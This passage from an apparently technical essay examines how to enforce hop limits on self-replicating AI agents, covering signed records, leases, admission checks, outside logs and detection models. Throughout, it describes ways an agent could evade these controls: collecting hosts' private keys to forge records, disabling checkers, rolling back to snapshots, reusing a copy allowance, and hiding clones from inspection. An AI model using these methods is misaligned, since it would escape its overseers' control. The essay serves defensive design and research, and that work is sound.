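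Now suppose somebody changes Birch's hop number from 2 to 0. If Cedar then counted as hop 1, the copy on Dogwood would be at hop 2 and its line could continue for two more hops. But Birch signed the number 2, so its signature no longer matches the entry. The hash check also fails, because the altered entry has a different hash, say 31d8, while Cedar's entry still contains 9f42.

A forger with some of the hosts' private keys can get further:

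| Keys the forger has | What the forger does | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's | Changes Birch's number to 0 and signs a matching entry for Cedar | Birch's signature |
| Birch's | Changes Birch's number to 0 and signs Birch's entry again | The hash in Cedar's entry |
| Birch's and Cedar's | Signs both entries again, with the numbers 0 and 1 | The numbering, because 0 cannot follow Ash's 1 |
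| Ash's and Cedar's | Signs a new entry for Ash with Cedar as the next host, leaves Birch out, and gives Cedar the number 2 | None |

Changing a number never works, even if the forger has all three hosts' keys. The designer's entry fixes the start at 0, and each later number has to be one higher than the last, so the checker could ignore the numbers and count the entries. To lower the count, a forger has to remove entries, which in this example takes the keys of the hosts on both sides of the gap.

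A failed check doesn't always identify the culprit. If the hash in Cedar's entry does not match Birch's entry, Birch may have changed its entry after Cedar signed, or Cedar may have signed a false hash to make Birch look guilty. Gray and colleagues raised a similar concern about audit logs, where machines could conspire to incriminate an honest machine between them. They suggested that an auditor might sometimes have to see the same apparent attack on several agents that took different routes before imposing serious penalties. The uncertainty matters less for a hop limit, because a checker can reject the copy without knowing who altered its record.

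The record also contains nothing about what the agent did on each machine. Jansen and Karygiannis explain how execution tracing can fill that gap. Each host logs the agent's operations and hands over a hash of the log when the agent leaves. If the owner becomes suspicious, the host has to produce the full log, and the hash reveals whether anyone has changed it since. Such a log could contain the instruction that replaced a three with a zero. But the logs are large, and owners look at them only when something already seems wrong.

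### When the agent is the forger

All these methods were designed for honest agents running on dishonest hosts. A hop limit reverses those roles, because the agent is now the party that might change the count. A signature check still detects a change no matter who made it, but the original assumption about who has the keys no longer applies.

A dishonest shop has only its own private key, but an agent that breaks into every machine on its route can collect keys as it goes. Palisade's agents had root access to their targets, so they could have read any private key stored in an ordinary file. With all the keys, an agent a thousand hops from the original could present a valid record of just two hops. It would sign a new entry for the first host that names the current machine as the next host, and leave out every host in between.

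The signatures therefore have to come from something the agent does not control. A security chip can keep a private key secret even from an agent with root access, but the agent may still be able to have the chip sign a false statement. Jansen and Karygiannis warned of a similar problem with hosts that sign at an agent's request. The host has to include enough context, such as the time and the query, to prevent the agent from getting arbitrary information signed. For a hop record, the signer would have to observe the copying directly. A hypervisor or a network gateway might be able to do this. It would almost certainly detect a transfer as large as a set of model weights, but it would still have to identify which agent the weights belonged to and which copy had sent them.

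An outside timestamping service could also sign the hash of each new entry along with the time, so that nobody could later pass off a rewritten entry as an old one. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, Yee considered this for mobile agents but worried that it would slow them down, because an agent would have to stay on each machine until the next time period began. For a self-replicating agent, that delay would be welcome, though it would affect only agents that used the service. If the service used one-hour periods and every hop needed a new period, four hops would take at least three hours.

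Agents could also keep records for each other. In mutual itinerary recording, two cooperating agents report their movements to each other, and each checks the other's route for inconsistencies. The method assumes that few hosts are malicious and that the hosts the two agents visit are unlikely to conspire. Two copies from the same lineage would be a poor pair, because if one has code that resets its count, the other probably has it too.

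Signed records work best for agents that have permission to spread. A company's agents might be allowed to start copies at three cloud providers, each of which signs an entry from its hypervisor whenever a copy starts another. No provider can see the whole lineage, and the three may be unwilling to share a counter. But any of them could read a copy's depth from its record, and an agent with root access to its own virtual machine could not forge the signatures. Unlike a locked-away counter, the record follows the agent from one organisation to the next, so no one has to hold the count for all of them.

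Even a perfect record is useful only if someone checks it. Karjoth and colleagues say that the owner can detect an altered agent "upon its return", which is reasonable for a shopping agent. The owner cannot use the prices it collects until it returns, so every successful trip ends with an inspection. A self-replicating agent has no such reason to return, and its designer may never see any of its descendants.

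Publicly verifiable signatures help because any host along the way can check the record, but it has to do so before it runs the copy. Palisade's agents installed the copies themselves, so if a target had contained a program for checking records, they could have switched it off first.

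## The case for refusing service to agents without a valid record

An agent cannot switch off a check that runs on a machine it does not control. Hosts and services can therefore use admission checks, in which they inspect an agent's record before running or serving it. A cloud provider can ask for the record before starting the agent, a company that sells access to an AI model can ask before answering a request, and another agent can ask before agreeing to help. An altered copy that might otherwise avoid inspection then faces it whenever it needs something from one of them.

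Suppose the copy on Dogwood, which is at hop 4 and must not copy itself, tries to rent a machine called Elm for a fifth hop. If it presents its true record, the provider counts four hops and refuses. If it has changed Birch's number, Birch's signature fails and the provider refuses. If it has deleted the record, the provider refuses for that reason alone. In every case no copy starts on Elm, so evidence of an old change prevents a new copy. The provider does not have to work out who made the change or find the copy's relatives. (This still depends on signing keys that the agent cannot use.)

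The rule about missing records is essential because without it an altered copy could delete its record to avoid detection. But the rule shuts out some honest agents. Suppose that one launch in 100,000 comes from an altered copy, and that one honest launch in 1,000 lacks a valid record because somebody lost it or a signing service was down. The provider would turn away about 100 honest customers for every altered copy. Those customers would probably go to a competitor that does not check, which gives each provider a reason to drop the rule unless the others keep it.

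A provider also has to verify that the record belongs to the agent presenting it. It can ask the agent to sign a random number with the private key that matches the record. This stops an agent from using a stranger's record, but a copy may have both its parent's record and private key.

### Registration and limited tokens

Researchers at Northeastern University considered such a copy when they designed a system for controlling how agents contact each other. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a central service, the Provider, that keeps a register of people and their agents. It works as follows:

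1. A person opens an account with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that the person is human.
2. The person registers an agent and supplies its public keys, its device and its network address. The person also uploads a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact this one and how many one-time keys each may have.
3. When another agent wants to make contact, it asks the Provider. If the policy allows the contact and the agent has keys left, the Provider hands over one key and reduces the agent's remaining number by one.
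4. The agent presents the key to the agent it wants to reach, which replies with a token. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. Once the token has expired or reached its maximum, the receiving agent refuses further requests, and the sender must return to the Provider for another key.

A parent agent can give a child all its keys and tokens, but it cannot register the child, because only verified people can register agents. The child can therefore only pose as its parent, and the two share the same limits. If the policy for contacting another agent allows ten keys and each token allows ten requests, the parent and all its copies can send that agent 100 requests in total, however many copies there are. The tokens also become useless if the parent's owner deactivates the parent or the other agent's owner blocks it.

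Syros and colleagues tested a system against eight attacks, including an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. The system blocked all but one, in which an attacker with a valid token could keep sending requests until the token ran out. The checks added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, so the delay is not much of an objection.

The researchers call the human check crucial, but it may be easy to get round because agents can now hire people. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RentaHuman, a platform through which agents pay people to do physical tasks. Someone hired this way could presumably open an account and register a copy, so registration would depend on whether the agent could pay.

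SAGA also limits requests rather than copies. The Provider cannot distinguish a child from its parent, so it has no hop count to check and may never detect that more than one program is running. A copy that doesn't need to contact other agents can ignore the system.

### Giving each copy its own entry

The alternative is to make every copy identify itself as a copy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal rules into the systems that agents use, requires agents to register each copy when they make it, as a child entry under its parent. A component attached to the parent refuses to pass on regulated dealings for a child without an entry. The rules can also require registered agents to report any unregistered agent they meet.

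Registration alone does not stop copies from multiplying their parent's permissions. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. Each successor passes the same checks as the parent and receives the same permission, so the pair can spend 200 units even though no individual decision was wrong.

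The proposed solution is a ledger outside the agents' control. When an agent divides into two, the ledger ends the parent's permission and starts the children's in a single step, and the children's shares cannot add up to more than the parent had left. If the parent has already spent 20 of its 100 units, the children might get 50 and 30. Restoring an older version of an agent does not recover the units it has spent, because the restored version counts as a new agent and requires a new decision about its permission.

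The ledger also lists every copy's ancestors. If an administrator revokes one ancestor, all its descendants lose their permissions at their next checked action, including those that were offline during the revocation. Zhu and Wang point out that nobody has to find or stop the programs. This is a large advantage over hunting for copies one at a time. A hop limit would also be easy to add to the ledger.

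Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that every action that matters passes through a checkpoint connected to the ledger. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test replays, though it did not verify who sent the requests. The scheme combines refusal with the locked-away count, and it needs somebody to run the ledger. Hosts that cannot agree on a ledger would have to fall back on signed records.

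### A six-hour lease

An admission check at launch has no effect on an agent that alters its record afterwards. A lease, which is a short permission that lapses unless a checker renews it, can deal with this by making the agent pass the check repeatedly.

Suppose a checker inspects a copy's record at 12:00 and signs a lease that is valid until 18:00, which the copy is supposed to renew every three hours. At 13:00 the copy resets its hop count to zero. Services that check only the lease keep serving the copy because the lease is still genuine. At 15:00 the copy can either present the altered record, which the checker rejects, or skip the renewal. In both cases the lease expires at 18:00, five hours after the change.

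What the copy loses at 18:00 depends on who asks for leases:

| Who requires a valid lease | What the copy loses | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor it runs on | Its machine, because the hypervisor shuts it down | Any files it has already sent elsewhere |
| The company that supplies its AI model | That model | Its machine, and any other model it can run there |
| A database or payment service | The data or the money | Its machine and its model |
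| Nobody | Nothing | Everything |

Restoring an earlier saved state defeats a simple carried counter, but it does not help the copy here because the restored lease still expires at 18:00. Setting back the clock on the copy's machine does not help either, since each service uses its own clock.

The parent's lease must also cover its children, because giving each child a new six-hour lease would bring back the fresh-hour problem. If children inherit the parent's expiry time, every program that depends on the 12:00 lease loses its permission at 18:00, including programs nobody knows about.

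Shorter leases reduce the damage but make honest agents more dependent on the checker. With a six-hour lease and renewal every three hours, an honest agent can survive an outage of up to three hours, and a dishonest agent gets between three and six hours of service after it alters its record.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes much shorter leases. His example is a coding assistant that launches 50 sub-agents and then starts producing faulty code. The operator stops the assistant, but the sub-agents have access tokens that last an hour, and they keep changing the company's software until the tokens expire.

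In Deochake's design, the parent signs a "heartbeat" every ten seconds that contains the number of the current interval. To use a service, a child must combine a recent heartbeat with its own signature on a random number from the service. The service checks both signatures and its own clock, without contacting a central authority. Once the parent stops, its children lose access within 40 seconds, compared with an hour for the tokens. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the predicted time.

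This works because the operator can stop the parent. A parent that has escaped its operator can keep signing heartbeats for its descendants, and so can anyone who steals its signing key. Deochake keeps the key in protected hardware to prevent theft, but that would not stop a runaway parent from using it. Enforcing a hop limit would therefore require heartbeats from a checker outside the lineage. That checker would have to produce 8,640 heartbeats a day at one every ten seconds, while a six-hour lease renewed every three hours needs eight renewals a day.

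### Deployed standards and drafts

The basic technology for short leases is already widely used. The OAuth standard lets a program act for a user without the user's password, and its access tokens typically last 15 to 60 minutes, according to Deochake. The SPIFFE standard identifies programs inside and across data centres, typically with certificates that last an hour. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, calls SPIFFE widely deployed and recommends building on such standards for AI agents.

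Under the recommendations of Kasselman and colleagues, the system that issues an agent's credentials can examine the agent's software and surroundings, both at the start and at each renewal. It could also examine a hop record, although their proposal is about identity and permissions rather than copying. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted their work and replaced their document with its own, which is still a draft.

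The IETF draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) counts several dozen other drafts by individuals that deal with some part of agent identity or delegation. Delegation is when one agent passes part of its authority to another. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a verifiable history of delegations to OAuth tokens.

Several proposals also deal with the number of steps, including *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), *AIP* (2026), *AgentCap* (2026), *Bounded Agents* (2026) and the *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026).

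| Proposal | Maximum depth | How the limit works | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Optional | The system must validate the whole chain and may limit its length | Research proposal |
| *AIP* | 3 by default | The first block of the token sets the maximum | Research proposal |
| *AgentCap* | Set by a rule for each pair of agent types | A verifier checks every signature from the newest step back to the root | Research proposal |
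| *Bounded Agents* | Set at the start of a session | The surrounding infrastructure tracks it, and agents cannot negotiate | Research proposal |
| Yakung | 10 | A central issuer signs every credential and adds one at each step | Individual IETF draft |

Yakung's draft comes closest to the hop record from Ash to Dogwood. Each credential contains its depth and a list of its ancestors' identifiers, and a checker confirms that the list is exactly one longer than the depth. A child's credential cannot outlast its parent's. The issuer also keeps a hash-chained log. Each entry's hash covers the event type, credential identifier and time, but not the agent's name or permissions. Someone with access to the log could therefore change the name or permissions without breaking the chain.

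All five limits count delegations, but an agent can copy itself without delegating anything. Suppose an agent with a credential at depth 3 copies itself and its credential to four other machines. There are now five programs, all at depth 3. In Yakung's scheme, the issuer receives no request, so it adds nothing to the count, and all five programs pass the check until the credential expires or somebody revokes it.

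Keeping the private key in hardware would make this harder, if services also required a signature from that key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes such keys for AI agents, modelled on the passkeys people use to log in to websites. A copy on another machine would lack the key and have to request its own credential, which would let the issuer count it. The copy could still send its requests through the original machine if the agent there signed them.

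Some research systems also record actual descent. *Code Is the Body* (2026) describes OurArk, in which agents create descendants by copying and adapting their own software. Each descendant receives a generation number and a permanent record of its direct parent. The generation number counts copying steps, which the delegation proposals do not do, but nothing in OurArk requires a cloud provider to ask for it.

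Government guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, and it drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST was still requesting comments in November, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) A provider that wanted to require hop records today could therefore use established tools for identity and expiry, but would have to choose or invent the record format.

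### Agents that need nobody's permission

Refusal works only on an agent that needs something from whoever refuses. The Toronto worm ran its own model on stolen computers, so it needed nothing from anyone who could refuse it. An agent that starts out with a commercial model may be able to switch to one it runs itself, since Air and colleagues list switching models among the ways an agent could make itself easier to deploy.

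Some hosts would probably never ask for a record. Qu and colleagues regard accounts tied to a verified identity as a choke point for agents that earn their own money. But some cloud services accept cryptocurrency, and an agent can control a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank or a legal identity. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control of this kind affects such agents' "prevalence, not existence".

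That is less discouraging than it may sound, because a hop limit is itself about prevalence.

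## Whether a carried record can show deletion and extra copies

A provider can refuse a record with a reset count only if the reset makes the record invalid. Changing a number does this, because the host's signature then no longer matches. But an agent can also lower its count without changing any entry, by reverting to a version of itself from before the count went up. The lower number was correct then, so the host's signature on it still matches.

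### Going back to an earlier state

The agent that went from Ash to Birch, Cedar and Dogwood saved a complete snapshot of itself on Ash, at hop 1, when its record held only the designer's starting entry. The copy on Dogwood, at hop 4, must not copy itself, so it fetches the snapshot, starts it on Dogwood and shuts itself down. This is called rollback, and it leaves Dogwood running a program with a count of 1 and a record whose only entry the designer really did sign.

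A careful checker could still notice that the starting entry names Ash as the next host, while the program is running on Dogwood. The agent can fix this by running the snapshot on Ash and having Ash sign a new entry that names Dogwood, which uses one hop. The new copy on Dogwood is at hop 2, with two hops left, and passes every check.

The new record is technically true, because the program on Dogwood is a child of the program on Ash. It omits the other line, through Birch and Cedar, because the snapshot is older than that line. The old copy can also leave its replacement a file of notes and stolen passwords, so the agent loses very little by starting again.

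Truncation, or cutting the latest entries off a record, has the same effect without a snapshot. Cutting three of the four entries from Dogwood's record leaves exactly what the snapshot contained. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that any opening stretch of a valid chain is also valid, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. Truncation also requires fewer keys than removing an entry from the middle. Leaving out Birch alone required the keys of both Ash and Cedar, but Ash's key is enough to drop everything after Ash.

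Researchers knew of this problem with shopping agents. Al-Jaljouli describes a host that saves an agent's state on its first visit and restores it on the second, which erases every offer the agent collected in between. In the proposed defence, the agent asks each host to clear its memory before the agent leaves. Al-Jaljouli accepts that a host may ignore the request, and relies on execution logs to trace the refusal. A self-replicating agent trying to restore its old state would not make the request.

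### A second signature from the previous host

*Defenses against the Truncation of Computation Results of Free-Roaming Agents* (Cheng and Wei, 2002) proposed a stronger defence. In its protocol N1, a host's entry is valid only if the previous host signs it too. The previous host keeps a list of the agents that have left it and signs only once for each agent.

If Birch and Dogwood collude to remove Cedar, Birch has to replace its entry with one that names Dogwood as the next host, and Ash has to sign the replacement. Ash refuses because it has already signed for this agent. Each host also checks that the two hosts before it are different machines, which stops one machine from acting as its own neighbour.

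N1 assumes that hosts have published keys and that no more than two of them conspire. If Ash conspires with Birch and Dogwood, it can sign again. Cheng and Wei say that more general versions of N1 can withstand more conspirators, but each still has a limit.

In *Analysis of a Free Roaming Agent Result-Truncation Defense Scheme*, Zhou, Onieva and Lopez found a separate problem, caused by revisits. N1 uses temporary keys to hide the hosts' identities, and each host creates the key that the next host will co-sign with. If an agent goes from Birch to Cedar and straight back to Birch, Cedar co-signs Birch's second entry with a key that Birch created. Birch can therefore forge that signature and, with one later conspirator, cut out everything after its second visit.

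One repair forbids agents from going straight back to the host they just left. Another has each host create its own temporary key and send only the public half to its predecessor. In a later version by Zhou and colleagues, the host also signs its temporary key inside the part of the entry that only the owner can read, so the owner can detect a substituted key when the agent returns. That version also withstands at most two conspirators. A hop record doesn't have to hide its hosts, so they could avoid this loophole by co-signing with their ordinary published keys.

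Cheng and Wei's other protocol, N2, detects stemming, an attack related to truncation, in which conspirators grow a false stem of entries. It identifies the exact pair responsible so that they can be prosecuted, but it does not prevent truncation.

Limits on the number of conspirators are little use against a program that takes over every host on its route. The Toronto worm copied itself to about 20 machines in an average run, so if those machines had held the signing keys, it would have had about 20 conspirators. The co-signatures, like ordinary signatures on a hop record, would have to come from signers that the agent can't control.

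Even with honest signers, N1 does not fit self-replicating agents well. A shopping agent leaves each host once, so a second request for a signature is suspicious. A self-replicating agent may have permission to make several children on Birch, and each child needs its own entry. Ash cannot distinguish a request for a second child from an attempt to cut off the first child's line. Ash could limit how many of Birch's children it signs for, to three for example, but it would then be keeping a count for Birch, which is a small version of the locked-away counter.

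### A correct hop count and 120 copies

Now suppose that nobody cheats at all. Each copy makes three children, and the limit is four hops. The number of copies is

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120,

and every one of them is within the limit. The administrator of Dogwood has a perfect record of a single line, which contains the copy on Dogwood and its three ancestors. The other 116 copies appear nowhere in it. The record would look exactly the same if each copy had made only one child and there were four copies in the world.

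Numbering the children would help a little, since a copy whose record lists it as its parent's third child probably has at least two siblings. But a dishonest parent can give every child the number one.

A better method is to have the copies divide an allowance, as Telescript agents did. Each copy carries the number of further copies that it and its descendants may make. A copy holding 8 uses 1 to make a child, gives the child 3 and keeps 4. However the copies divide the allowance after that, the original holder and its descendants can never total more than nine programs. Each allowance has a unique serial number, and the parent signs a statement of how it divided the allowance, so any checker can confirm that 1, 3 and 4 add up to 8.

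This works until somebody saves the copy while it holds the 8 and runs the saved state twice.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance at the start | 8 | 8 |
| Spent on making a child | 1 | 1 |
| Given to the child | 3, on Elm | 3, on Fir |
| Kept by the parent | 4 | 4 |

The two runs have made two copies and can make 14 more, for a total of 16 from an allowance of 8. Ten runs would give 80. Both statements have valid signatures and correct arithmetic, and the child on Elm has no information about the child on Fir. Only comparing the statements shows that the parent divided the same allowance twice.

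### Two sites that each see a normal sequence

Hardware login keys, small devices that send a website a counter with each login, have the same problem. The website can suspect a clone if the counter is no higher than it was at the last login. *True2F* (2018) explains why this check can fail if the device uses one counter for all websites.

Suppose a thief clones a key when its counter is at 50. The thief logs in to one site and the owner to another, and both keys send 51. Then they swap sites, and both keys send 52. Each site has received 51 followed by 52, which is what an uncloned key would send. If the two sites compared their login records, they would find two logins numbered 51 and two numbered 52.

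*A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) proposes a way for a single site to detect a cloned key. At each login, the site sends the key a random value, and the key saves a hash of it for the next login. The original and the clone start with the same saved hash. The first to log in gets a new one, so when the other logs in with the old hash, the site finds no match.

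A service could treat agents the same way. It would also detect a restored snapshot, because the snapshot's saved value would be out of date. But this works only if both copies visit the same service, and an agent that runs a saved state twice can send the copies to different services.

### Electronic coins that identify a cheat

Designers of electronic money have to deal with copying too, because a digital coin is only a file. A shop can call the bank during every sale to ask whether somebody has already spent the coin. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, considered this rather expensive. In their design, the shop can accept a coin without calling, and an honest customer stays anonymous, but the bank can identify a customer who spends the same coin twice. In outline, it works as follows:

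1. The customer, Alice, hides her account number in the coin many times over. Each time she splits it into two halves that look random on their own. If the account number is 0110, one half might be 1011 and the other 1101, which differs from the first exactly where the account number has a 1.
2. Alice prepares twice as many of these pairs as the coin needs. The bank opens a random half of them to check that she used her real account number, and signs the rest without seeing them.
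3. When Alice pays, the shop picks a random string of zeros and ones. At each position, the shop's digit determines which half Alice has to reveal.
4. Later, the shop sends the coin and Alice's answers to the bank.

One payment gives the bank one half of each pair, which reveals nothing about Alice. If she spends the coin again at another shop, that shop picks its own random string. Wherever the two strings differ, the bank receives both halves of the pair and can work out her account number. With 20 positions, two random strings are identical about once in a million times.

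But the bank can detect the double spending only after both shops deposit their coins. Until then, each shop holds a valid coin and Alice has two purchases.

Chaum and his co-authors also considered a dishonest second shopkeeper, who helps Alice by sending the bank the same answers as the first shop. The bank then has a duplicate coin but no new halves. It can tell that one of the shops is lying, but not which one, and it cannot trace Alice. They solve this by giving every shop a fixed string that differs from every other shop's in many places.

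Lam (2002), in *A Mobile Agent Clone Detection System Using General Transferable E-Cash*, applied the idea to mobile agents. When a host sends an agent on, the next host sends it a random challenge x, and it must answer with

r = kx + U,

where U is the host's identity and k is a secret number that it uses only for this agent. A single answer reveals nothing about U, because every possible U fits it with some value of k. Two answers are enough to solve for both. If the challenges 2 and 6 produce the answers 17 and 37, then k is 5 and U is 7. (The real system does this arithmetic with very large numbers, and signatures prevent a host from using a false identity.)

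Each agent carries the answers in what Lam calls a passport. If a host sends out two clones, their passports are the same up to that host and then diverge. Someone who has both passports can identify the host from its two answers, but one passport is not enough.

Lam notes that the clones can do harm until somebody finds two of them. The system also relies on an agent never returning to a host. If it does return, the host can delete the record of that loop from the passport, and investigators may later blame the wrong machine. The passport also grows at every stop. Lam had no plans to build the system because schemes of this kind are so complex.

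Lam's system looks for unauthorised clones, which share an identifier, and permits copies that have their own identifiers. In a family of agents allowed to copy themselves, however, two records that diverge at Birch usually mean only that Birch's copy had two children. The allowance of 8 is the equivalent of the coin, and dividing it a second time is the evidence of cheating. If the parent's identity is already public, the two signed statements prove the second division without any hidden account number.

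### The chance of catching two clones

How likely is anyone to have two conflicting records to compare? Suppose that someone runs a saved state several times, that checkers inspect each resulting clone independently with probability 0.1, and that they share all their records. With two clones, the chance that checkers inspect both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. With n clones, the chance that they inspect at least two is

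1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

| Clones of one saved state | Chance that checkers inspect at least two |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 40 | 92% |

The chance of detection does not pass one half until there are 17 clones. An agent that doubles its allowance by running its saved state only twice will probably never face a comparison. Detection becomes likely only after the agent has made the many copies that a copying limit is supposed to prevent.

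These figures are probably too optimistic, because checkers often do not share records. If the same checkers were split into ten equal groups that shared records only internally, the chance of exposing twenty clones would fall from 61 percent to about 16 percent, because two of the clones would have to reach the same group.

The chance of detection also depends on the number of separate runs. If someone runs the "8" state twice and both runs use their whole allowance, there are 18 programs in two families of nine. Two programs from the same family do not conflict, so the checkers need at least one from each family to find a conflict. The chance of getting both is (1 − 0.9⁹)², or about 38 percent.

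The inspections may not be independent either. If both clones use the same cloud provider, one sweep of its machines could catch them together, which would raise the chance of finding both well above 1 percent. But an agent can avoid inspection deliberately. *Personal Marks and Community Certificates* (2011), about detecting cloned smartphones, assumes that the attacker keeps the clone switched off except when it needs to connect. Similarly, a lineage could send one copy with a clean record to every service that checks and have it pass the results to the others, so checkers would never inspect a second clone.

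### A log that somebody else keeps

With an outside log, a checker can detect missing entries without relying on luck. Whenever a copy makes a child, something outside the agent's control adds the new entry to an append-only log, where no one can change or remove old entries. When the copy on Dogwood presents a record with one entry, the checker finds four entries for that copy in the log and rejects the record.

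*BioFirewall* describes a check that needs only the hash of the record's newest entry and the number of entries, so the log does not have to hold the whole record. Both values must come from an independent source, because an administrator who controls both the record and the hash can shorten the record and recompute the hash.

A log can also protect a divided allowance, much as Zhu and Wang's ledger does. Once the log contains a division of the 8, a reader can detect a second division with the same serial number. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies a similar rule to records of what AI agents do. Its system groups the entries into batches and publishes a short fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain. If one recorder publishes two fingerprints for the same batch number, the earlier one stands and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

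Cost would not be an obstacle. Bindschaedler and his co-authors calculate from 100 trial transactions on a test network that publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30. In their tests on simulated agent activity, the full system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked record and raised no false alarms. With batching, however, an agent that takes over its host still has a short time to rewrite entries before the host publishes them.

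The chance of exposing a second division rises from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent for copies that have to use the log. But services must refuse any allowance whose division is missing from the log, because otherwise the second run can leave its division out.

### Records that were false from the start

The log also preserves false entries. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a harness, the software that runs an AI agent's commands and usually writes the record of what it did. They added a hash chain to one harness and altered the harness to write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

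Dai and his co-authors also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. If an agent writes its own hop record, an outsider likewise has to trust the agent. It can leave a child out of the record when it creates the child, so there is no entry to delete later.

*Hearsay* checks the harness's records against a separate ledger, kept outside the harness at the points where it had to contact the model or act on its surroundings. Comparing the two shows what the harness left out and what it invented. On one set of runs, with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of 84 clean ones. It also found a fault nobody had planted, which was that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

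For copying, the second writer could be a cloud provider's launch service, because no copy can start on the provider's machines without it. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in systems of AI agents, calls such recorders witnesses. Each witness numbers its entries in order on every channel it watches. If a log contains launches 1, 2 and 4, a checker can tell that launch 3 is missing, but not what it was.

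A carried record can show deletion and extra copies only on channels that have a witness. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). Hash chains and signatures protect integrity. Completeness requires an independent record that every relevant event must reach, and even then an auditor cannot rule out that something bypassed every recorded route.

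Zhao's test for claims about AI agents applies to the claim that a lineage has made no more than eight copies. A ninth copy with a valid signature would contradict the claim. A second division of the same allowance would prove cheating, but the two runs together might still have made fewer than nine copies. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the log covers every place where a copy could start. With neither a ninth copy nor that evidence, the claim is undecidable. In the Toronto laboratory, the hypervisor could have supplied that evidence, since every machine the worm could reach ran on it.

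On the open internet, no log covers every machine. If the copy on Dogwood sends a child to an office computer that sends no reports, the numbering shows no gap and the allowance recorded in the log does not change.

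## How many copies exist when a checker first finds one

From here on, we assume that any checker who inspects a false record recognises it at once. The lineage still grows between the reset and the first inspection, and its size by then depends on how fast the copies multiply and how often checkers inspect them.

### A race between copying and checking

A continuous-time branching process can describe this race. Takashita also used a branching process, but followed launch requests generation by generation. Here, each copy makes new copies at a rate λ and meets a checker at a rate δ. If λ is one an hour, a copy makes one new copy an hour on average, at random moments, and each new copy immediately starts copying at the same rate. Time zero is when one copy resets its counter. The count includes that copy and its descendants, which inherit the false record, but not its relatives with accurate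 records.

When n copies are running, new copies appear at a total rate of nλ and checks happen at a total rate of nδ. Both totals grow in step with n, so the chance that the next event is a new copy rather than a check is always λ/(λ+δ), whether there are two copies or two thousand. For a checker to find the lineage when it has exactly n copies, the next event must be a new copy n − 1 times in a row, and then a check. The chance of that is

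P(n) = (λ/(λ+δ))^(n−1) · δ/(λ+δ).

The number of copies when a checker first finds one follows a geometric distribution, like the number of die rolls needed to get a six. Its mean is 1 + λ/δ. The table gives some values for a lineage in which each copy makes one new copy an hour.

| Average time between checks of the same copy | Mean number of copies at first detection | Median | 95th percentile | Mean time to first detection |
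|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.7 hours |
| Six hours | 7 | 5 | 20 | 1.9 hours |
| One day | 25 | 17 | 74 | 3.2 hours |
| One week | 169 | 117 | 505 | 5.1 hours |

With daily checks, the first detection usually comes within a few hours, because checkers have more copies to find as the lineage grows. Checking weekly instead of daily delays the first detection by less than two hours on average, but the lineage grows almost sevenfold in that time.

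The geometric distribution also holds when copies stop by themselves. Trapman and Bootsma (2008) showed this for infectious diseases in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*. They used queueing theory to work out how many animals on a farm, or patients in a hospital, are infectious when somebody notices the first case. In their analogy, the customers who arrive while one customer is being served correspond to the people infected by one person, and a random interruption corresponds to the first detection. The result holds for any distribution of infectious periods, as long as the rates of infection and detection stay constant while a person is infectious.

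For agents, it makes little difference if copies can stop before they are detected, unless the copies are short-lived. By Trapman and Bootsma's formula, with daily checks, the mean number of copies at first detection is 25 if copies run until detected and 23 if something else stops them after ten hours on average. If they run for two hours on average, the mean falls to 14, and 46 percent of lineages disappear before anyone checks them.

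A checker cannot estimate the size of the lineage from the age of the copy it finds. Lambert and Trapman (2011) proved in *Splitting trees stopped when the first clock rings and Vervaat's transformation* that the ages of the individuals present at first detection are independent of their number. With daily checks, the copy found has been running for 58 minutes on average, whether it is the only one or a hundred others exist.

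### Six hours to respond

Finding one copy does not stop the others. Until somebody acts, the expected size of the lineage grows by a factor of e^(λt), where t is the delay. With one copy an hour and a six-hour delay, this factor is e⁶, or about 400, so an average of 25 copies becomes about 10,000. (The lineage grows by a factor of 2.7 each hour rather than doubling, because a new copy does not wait an hour before it starts copying.)

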